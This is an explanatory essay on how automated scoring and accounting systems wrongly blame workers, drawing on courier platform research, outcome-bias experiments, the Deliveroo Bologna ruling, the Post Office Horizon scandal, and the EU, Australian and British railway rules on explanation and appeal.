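The call-centre workers also thought that the supervisor mattered more than the software. Some supervisors ignored small lapses, while others used the numbers against people. One BT worker had heard from someone in human resources that a manager who wanted someone out would find something in the system. That account is second-hand, and the researchers found many of their BT interviewees through a trade union, so the sample may lean towards people with grievances. Still, workers in both countries said that their treatment depended on the supervisor. Dencik and colleagues don't count how often anyone got a score changed. Courts and legislators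 have begun to decide whether workers have a legal right to an explanation or an appeal.

### What platform managers see

Companies have reasons to distrust workers' explanations. For *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) conducted 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers from ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers described couriers who fake their GPS location, work through duplicate accounts, or mark orders as delivered and keep the food. In one scheme, a courier posed as a customer, ordered food, collected it and then cancelled the order. The platform still had to pay the restaurant, which passed some of the money to the courier.

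It is hard to tell who is responsible for such schemes because couriers, restaurants and customers meet where the app can't observe them. Managers said they often noticed a problem only by luck, sometimes a week or two after it began. They usually checked whether their own system was badly set up before suspecting anyone. To test whether a courier had been at a restaurant, one manager compared the phone's reported location with its mobile or Wi-Fi signal, and another asked the restaurant.

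Their penalties were less cautious in some cases. One manager said the platform first informs the courier, then gives a warning, then blocks the account for a while and finally closes it. Another described a rule that blocked couriers for a couple of hours as soon as the system detected something suspicious. The manager said this greatly reduced gaming and fraud, which is plausible, but an innocent courier loses a couple of hours' work before anyone has checked. The managers gave no figures for how often innocent couriers were blocked.

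The most useful measure in the study is a two-digit code that one platform gave customers to read out to the courier at the door. It provides better evidence at the point where the dispute arises by recording that both parties were present at the handover, much as Audita's signed receipts do. Reports of orders marked as delivered but never received fell from about 2% to about 0.2% as more deliveries used the code.

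A code can also protect honest couriers. One courier told Human Rights Watch that the Texan company Favor deactivated her for failing to complete a delivery. She sent photographs and location data, and Favor reinstated her, but only after she had gone a week without her sole source of income. A code deters customers who lie about missing food as well as couriers who keep it, so the fall in reports on the other platform doesn't show how many of the earlier reports were the couriers' fault. Using a code also takes the courier extra time at the door, which a fair on-time score would have to allow for.

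Misconduct is a substantial problem in some workplaces. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026) studies a parcel company whose drivers sometimes record a failed delivery without having tried. According to the company, these false records are the most common reason parcels go back to the seller. A monitor that attributed every failed delivery to an absent customer or a closed road would therefore excuse a lot of misconduct there. The company audits failed deliveries every day, but most of the drivers' pay is fixed. The paper warns that making drivers bear more of the financial risk could make their incomes unstable, because much of the outcome is beyond their control. This is Holmström's argument about luck in workers' pay.

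Dasgupta and colleagues relied on what managers chose to tell them and had no access to the platforms' internal documents. Because they asked about workers who game the system, their study provides little information about workers whom the system blames by mistake. It does show that cheating by some workers also harms innocent ones. When couriers turned down deliveries to drive up the fee, one platform capped fees for everyone, and the use of fake GPS signals led to closer tracking of couriers who had never used them.

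### People punish bad luck too

It would be unfair to compare the software with a perfect judge, because people are prone to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when chance determined the result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, including everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the result was good. Those who were asked said the result shouldn't count, but it still affected their ratings.

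Brownback and Kuhn (2019) ran a stricter test in *Understanding Outcome Bias*. One participant, the worker, chose how much effort to make, and both effort and luck affected the result. A second participant, acting as the employer, saw exactly how much effort the worker had made and could punish them. Luck should have been irrelevant, because the employer had nothing more to learn from the result. The employers still judged unlucky workers more harshly than lucky ones who had made the same effort.

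Two obvious remedies for this bias failed. Third parties with no stake in the result were just as biased as the employers, and employers who could choose whether to learn about the worker's luck didn't avoid the information that biased them. The bias seems to arise partly because luck changes what people believe about a worker. Participants thought that lucky workers tried harder in general than unlucky workers who had made the same effort.

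These were laboratory experiments, and a warehouse manager who has seen the conveyor stop may judge fault better than the participants did. But the results make it likely that customers' ratings carry some of the same bias into the software, even when customers know that the restaurant was slow. They also suggest that sending a disputed score to a human reviewer isn't enough. A company could have the reviewer judge the courier's conduct from the times of arrival, pickup and travel before learning whether the order was late. The company would have to require this order of review, because the employers in Brownback and Kuhn's experiment didn't avoid the biasing information when they had the choice.

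Nobody appears to have compared how often a scoring system and a group of managers, given the same late orders, blame a courier for someone else's delay. Without that comparison, the workers' complaints are good evidence that automated scores can be wrong, but not that managers would have been right more often.

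## Court findings and rules on blame assigned by automated systems

Workers who dispute a score usually have to persuade the company that produced it. If the dispute reaches court, a judge can question the company's witnesses and decide who loses when the company won't explain how the score works. A judge in Bologna did both in a case about the food-delivery company Deliveroo.

### Deliveroo's reliability score

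Until November 2020, Deliveroo's riders in Italy could book work sessions for the following week. The booking calendar opened every Monday at 11:00 for the 15% of riders with the best statistics, at 15:00 for the next 25% and at 17:00 for everyone else. One rider testified that he could book up to 40 hours in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second and one or two in the third.

Two figures determined a rider's group. The first, reliability, fell whenever a rider booked a session but didn't log in within 15 minutes of its start. The rider had to log in from inside the delivery zone, which the app checked using the phone's location. The second figure counted how often the rider was available on weekend evenings, when demand was highest.

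Deliveroo denied that cancelling at short notice affected these figures, but its website warned riders that cancelling less than 24 hours ahead could lower them, and its witness eventually accepted that this was possible. The rider said that late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the second group to the third. He estimated that he lost more than ten hours of bookable work a week as a result.

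Three trade unions sued, mainly because riders who went on strike lost points. Riders lost the same number of points whether they missed a session for no good reason or because they were on strike, ill or looking after a sick child. Deliveroo replied that it didn't know why riders missed sessions and didn't want to know, since they were self-employed.

Deliveroo's score recorded that a rider was absent, and the company penalised the absence without asking whether the rider had done anything wrong. The Tribunale di Bologna, in its *Ordinanza* of 31 December 2020, ruled that this was indirect discrimination, which means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

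Deliveroo's witness also said that the company already made two exceptions. If an accident kept a rider from working consecutive shifts, or if the platform crashed, staff could run a program that simulated the rider's attendance and restored the rider's earlier statistics. The judge concluded that Deliveroo could take reasons into account and had chosen not to in every other case. A company that corrects scores for its own outages will find it hard to argue that it cannot correct them for other reasons.

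The burden of proof mattered because Deliveroo never showed how it calculated the statistics, and the party with the burden loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under Italian discrimination law, the unions only had to present facts that made discrimination plausible, and Deliveroo then had to disprove or justify it. On the disputed cancellations, the judge added that Deliveroo had to explain its algorithm because it was the party with access to the evidence. Carinci, in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell’ordinamento italiano*, calls discrimination law a powerful way to make employers disclose how their algorithms work.

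This rule on proof would probably not help a rider who is late because of a slow kitchen or a closed bridge, since being late for those reasons doesn't put the rider in a protected group.

Deliveroo had dropped the booking system before the ruling, so the judge couldn't order the company to stop using it. She ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision on its website and in its riders' help pages, pay for an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, and pay the unions €50,000 in damages plus legal costs. The case establishes a fault in the system's design but not how many riders it harmed, because the unions didn't have to identify any rider who had lost points for striking and the judge didn't recalculate anyone's score.

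Summaries sometimes name the wrong software. The Bologna judge ruled against Deliveroo's booking system, but Fondazione Marco Biagi's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020) has the subtitle "Frank is a discriminatory algorithm". Frank was Deliveroo's name for the program that assigned orders, and the company said that program had nothing to do with the statistics.

### Missing money at the Post Office

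Horizon, the accounting software that the British Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999, was not AI, but it had the same weakness as a monitor that has access only to the final result. It used recorded transactions to calculate how much cash and stock a branch should hold, and reported a shortfall if the branch held less. The figure alone couldn't show whether someone had stolen money, a clerk had miscounted or the software had made an error.

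Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to cover shortfalls. The older contracts made them liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, but the Post Office often demanded the money without establishing any of these. At the end of an accounting period, a subpostmaster had to make up the shortfall or accept it as a debt to keep trading. Horizon had no option for disputing the figure, so anyone who disagreed had to call a helpline.

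Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, called repeatedly about shortfalls totalling about £25,000. The Post Office sued him, and in 2007 a judge held that he had to prove the accounts wrong because he had signed them. Castleton represented himself and lost. The order to pay the Post Office's costs, about £321,000, bankrupted him.

A group of 555 claimants later brought the case that exposed the software. A summary published by the Post Office Inquiry lists the questions before the court, which included whether bugs could cause discrepancies in branch accounts, whether outsiders could access those accounts remotely, and what information was available about them. The High Court of Justice answered these questions in *Judgment (No. 6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019).

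Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon, which Fujitsu built and ran, had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The original version, used until 2010, was not remotely robust, and its replacement was better but still had many faults. The High Court of Justice's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix to the judgment, lists the bugs and the years they occurred. One came to light in 2015 in Dalmellington, Scotland, when a subpostmaster tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen froze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000, which created a false shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu eventually found 112 such cases at 88 branches.

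Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert, change or delete branch transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge, although the Post Office had denied this for years. In the original version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look as if it came from the branch, so an investigator who trusted the log would have attributed it to the subpostmaster.

Fujitsu held Horizon's full transaction data and a log of known errors, and the Post Office could request the data. Subpostmasters had to explain shortfalls but had only the limited reports that Horizon produced for them, so they were the least able to investigate them.

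Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, stress how much depended on careful evidence from experts and witnesses. They were the claimants' barristers and so not neutral, but Castleton's case supports their point. He had complained about the same system twelve years earlier without the documents or experts to prove his case.

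The Post Office had also used Horizon data to prosecute hundreds of people for theft, fraud and false accounting. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It said the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a real loss, which the accused then had to disprove. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

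The public inquiry published the first volume of its report, which covers the human effects and compensation, in July 2025. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could make errors, but the Post Office had maintained that the system's data was always accurate. About 10,000 people were by then eligible for compensation, and the report says at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

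Blackstone consistency, which never lets uncertainty increase anyone's blame, would have had the opposite effect in these cases. If the record couldn't rule out a software error, the subpostmaster would have owed nothing. Some dishonest subpostmasters would have kept the money, so the organisation would have had a reason to keep better records.

### Three sets of rules

Judges decided these cases years after the events, but rules can require an organisation to explain or check a decision at the time. The European Union and Australia have such rules for platform workers, and Britain's railways have a much older system for deciding who is responsible for a late train.

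| | EU Platform Work Directive | Australia's Deactivation Code | Britain's railway rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides first** | Software or staff, but a person must decide to suspend or close an account | The platform, after a person has weighed the worker's reply | Network Rail staff, using recorded train times |
| **What the other side receives** | An explanation, with written reasons for the most serious decisions | A preliminary notice with reasons and a chance to reply | The incident and cause that Network Rail proposes |
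| **How to contest it** | Ask the platform for a review, then go to a national court or authority | Apply to the Fair Work Commission | Dispute it with Network Rail, then go to industry bodies |

### Explanation and review in the EU

The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) is meant to protect more than 28 million people, according to EU figures in Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk*. It imposes three main duties that affect blame.

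Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and what the main criteria are. A worker can ask for an explanation of a particular decision and speak to a contact person about it. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes an account, or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

People must oversee the systems. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers. The staff who do this must have the authority to override those decisions, and only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account.

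Workers can also ask for a review. The platform must give a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform has to correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

These duties would have helped many of the couriers who couldn't find out why their scores had dropped. But the Directive doesn't require platforms to subtract delays that began before the courier picked up the order, so a platform could accurately explain that 12% of a courier's orders were late without checking how many were already late at the restaurant.

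It also leaves open who must prove that a courier was at fault. Fisher Phillips' *New EU Platform Work Directive Impacts Freelancers and Gig Economy* explains that a platform that appears to direct and control the work has the burden of proving that its workers are not employees. That burden doesn't extend to fault for each late order. But courts must be able to order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the restaurant's times.

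Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. In the months before, Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, described uncertainty about how they would do it. CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, an undated law firm guide, reports that Hungary had not yet taken any steps. In the days after the deadline, no full count of the countries that met it appeared to be available. Workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a courier in a country that is late has to rely on existing law.

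The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made by software alone. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million under this law, according to *Automated decisions* by the French regulator CNIL. Part of the case concerned temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. Uber's systems suspended some drivers for allegedly taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, according to a news report carried by Euronext. A detour around an accident can look the same on a map, so someone has to find out why the driver took it.

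The Dutch authority also said software had permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings. Uber denies this and says the suspensions were usually brief. It considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

### Deactivation in Australia

Since 2024, Australian law has protected some platform workers from unfair deactivation, even though they aren't employees. The Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code sets out the process for most cases:

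1. The platform warns the worker about the problem.
2. If it is still considering deactivation, it sends a preliminary notice with its reasons.
3. The worker can reply and ask for a discussion. In one case, Uber Eats allowed seven days for a reply and two for requesting a discussion.
4. A person considers the reply and makes the decision.
5. The platform tells the worker the result as soon as reasonably practicable.

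The worker can then apply to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, which can order the platform to restore the account and pay for lost work.

Umair Ayyub, who delivered food for Uber Eats in Canberra, lost his account in July 2025 because his approval rating was below 85%. His case was about who was responsible for the bad ratings. HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* reports that he blamed traffic, a lack of parking and difficulty getting into apartment buildings. Uber's reviewers could consider only five listed matters, which included none of these explanations.

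The ratings were weak evidence. Customers and merchants rated only 7.2% of deliveries, so 100 ratings would represent about 1,400 deliveries. Of Ayyub's last 100 ratings before the preliminary notice, 20 were negative, and nine of those came with no explanation. One merchant complained that Ayyub had no delivery bag, but Ayyub gave unchallenged evidence that he always used one. If a reviewer had discounted six of the 20 negative ratings, Ayyub's rating would have been 80 out of 94, or 85.1%, above the threshold.

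A three-member bench of the Commission ruled in April 2026 that the deactivation was unfair. Software had made every decision up to the preliminary notice, and the bench held that the Code requires a person to weigh the relevant considerations. It also found that Uber Eats had judged Ayyub partly on ratings he received before it told him about the threshold, and had never disclosed how it calculated his score. It ordered Uber Eats to restore his account and found that he should receive lost pay.

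The court's ruling means that a reviewer must be able to consider an explanation for bad ratings such as traffic, but may still reject it. The court did not have to decide how many bad ratings traffic had caused.

A worker also needs enough detail to give an explanation. The Fair Work Commission's *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026) concerns a courier whom two customers had accused of sexual misconduct, about a year apart. When Khan asked which delivery the second complaint was about, the caller from Uber gave him only the date. Khan then described a customer who seemed drunk and called that customer "he", but the complainant was a woman, so he may have been defending himself over the wrong delivery.

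Uber Eats restored Khan's access just after midnight on 20 July 2025 and sent a preliminary deactivation notice about 13 hours later. The Commission found that the company hadn't complied with the Code, and ordered it to restore his account and pay him for lost work. The company's failure to follow the required process doesn't by itself establish what happened at either customer's door.

The accuser may be the one at fault. In the first case decided under the law, driver Mohammad Hotak reported that passengers had assaulted him. According to ACTU's *Uber ordered to pay lost wages in first-ever unfair deactivation case*, the passengers then falsely accused him of threatening them, and Uber deactivated him for two months. The ACTU, Australia's trade union federation, supported Hotak, but it reports that the Commission also noted the lack of evidence against him. Uber restored his account during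 the case and argued that he needed no further remedy. The Commission disagreed because a platform could otherwise avoid paying for a mistake by reversing it once the worker sued.

Platforms win some cases too. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver’s challenge to deactivation* (2026) reports that Uber removed a driver, Anwar, after four complaints of rude and aggressive behaviour. He lost at the Commission, which then refused him permission to appeal, and the Federal Court dismissed his challenge and ordered him to pay costs. He had argued that the Commission's file left out documents Uber had been forced to produce, but the court explained that such documents don't automatically become evidence. Anwar had used a language model to prepare his submissions, and the court attributed his misunderstandings to it.

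The government has since changed the Code through the *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Amendment Instrument 2026*, dated 11 June (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026). All these deactivations took place under the earlier version.

### Late trains in Britain

Britain's railways assign responsibility for delays under the Delay Attribution Principles and Rules. A computer system records when trains pass certain points along the line. If a train loses three minutes or more between two of these points, staff at Network Rail, which runs the track, have to find the reason.

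The rules distinguish a primary delay, which an incident causes directly, from a reactionary delay, which results from an earlier delay to the same train or another one. Suppose a signal fails and holds a train for 10 minutes. The train reaches a junction late and delays a second train by 4 minutes, and the second train delays a third by 5 minutes by occupying a platform. Staff attribute all 19 minutes to the signal failure, even if three companies run the trains. A monitor that used only arrival times would blame each company for its own late train.

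When a late train delays another, the first train may be late for more than one reason. The general rule is to attribute the knock-on delay to the incident that contributed most to the first train's lateness. If a signal problem delayed the first train by 10 minutes and a slow departure delayed it by 3, all of the next train's delay is attributed to the signal problem. One might use the Shapley value to divide that delay between the two causes, but a single cause is much easier to record and check.

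Responsibility under these rules doesn't always mean fault. Network Rail is responsible for many delays caused by trespassers or severe weather, even when it could have done little to prevent them. The rules mainly determine who pays, and the payments serve more to compensate than to punish. Network Rail and the train companies pay each other at rates set in advance, and when one company delays another, the money passes through Network Rail.

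A train company that disagrees has a short time to object, after which the attribution stands. Staff from the two sides first try to settle the dispute, and more senior staff take over if they can't. The two sides can then ask the Delay Attribution Board, an industry body, for guidance. The last step is formal adjudication, so most disputes never need a judge.

The system is expensive. In the *Williams-Shapps Plan for Rail* (2021), the government counted almost 400 full-time staff attributing delays, and complained that their job was to argue about whose fault a delay was. This criticism seems a little unfair, since someone has to find the cause of a delay before anyone can fix it. The staff count doesn't show how many attributions companies dispute or how many are wrong.

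A courier platform could copy the tracing more easily than the appeals, since it already records many of the times involved. A train company has its own records and specialist staff, and it deals with Network Rail every day. A courier who loses £5 over a late order has none of these advantages, and contesting the penalty could easily cost more than £5 in lost working time. For small penalties, the platform would have to check the upstream times automatically before it lowers the courier's score.

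### Why court cases give no error rate

*Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making* (Ittimani, 2026) reports that the Australian Commission has received dozens of unfair deactivation claims. Uber has tens of thousands of drivers in the country. The drivers who bring claims are not a random sample, because they need time, evidence and often a union. Two earlier applicants without representation failed to persuade the Commission that the 85% threshold was unreasonable. Ayyub, who had a union and a lawyer, succeeded only on appeal.

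Court cases alone can't show how often a platform wrongly deactivates workers. Suppose a platform deactivates 10,000 workers, 60 of them sue and 40 win. Two-thirds of the claims succeeded, but the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.4%, if every worker who didn't sue was rightly deactivated, to 99.8%, if all of them were wrongly deactivated. The 40 wins wouldn't even show that 40 workers were innocent, because many successful claims concern an unfair process.

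A low error rate across all transactions can be just as misleading. The Post Office defended Horizon partly by arguing that bugs were rare compared with the enormous number of transactions it handled. If a bug creates a large false shortfall in one of every 10,000 monthly accounts, and theft or carelessness creates a real one equally often, the bug causes half of the large shortfalls even though more than 99.9% of accounts are free of it. An organisation that investigates only people with shortfalls needs to know what share of those shortfalls the software causes.

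An independent investigator could estimate how often an automated system wrongly accuses people by checking a random sample of accusations, including those that nobody appealed, against the full records. The Post Office and Fujitsu had most of the data for such a check years before the High Court examined Horizon.
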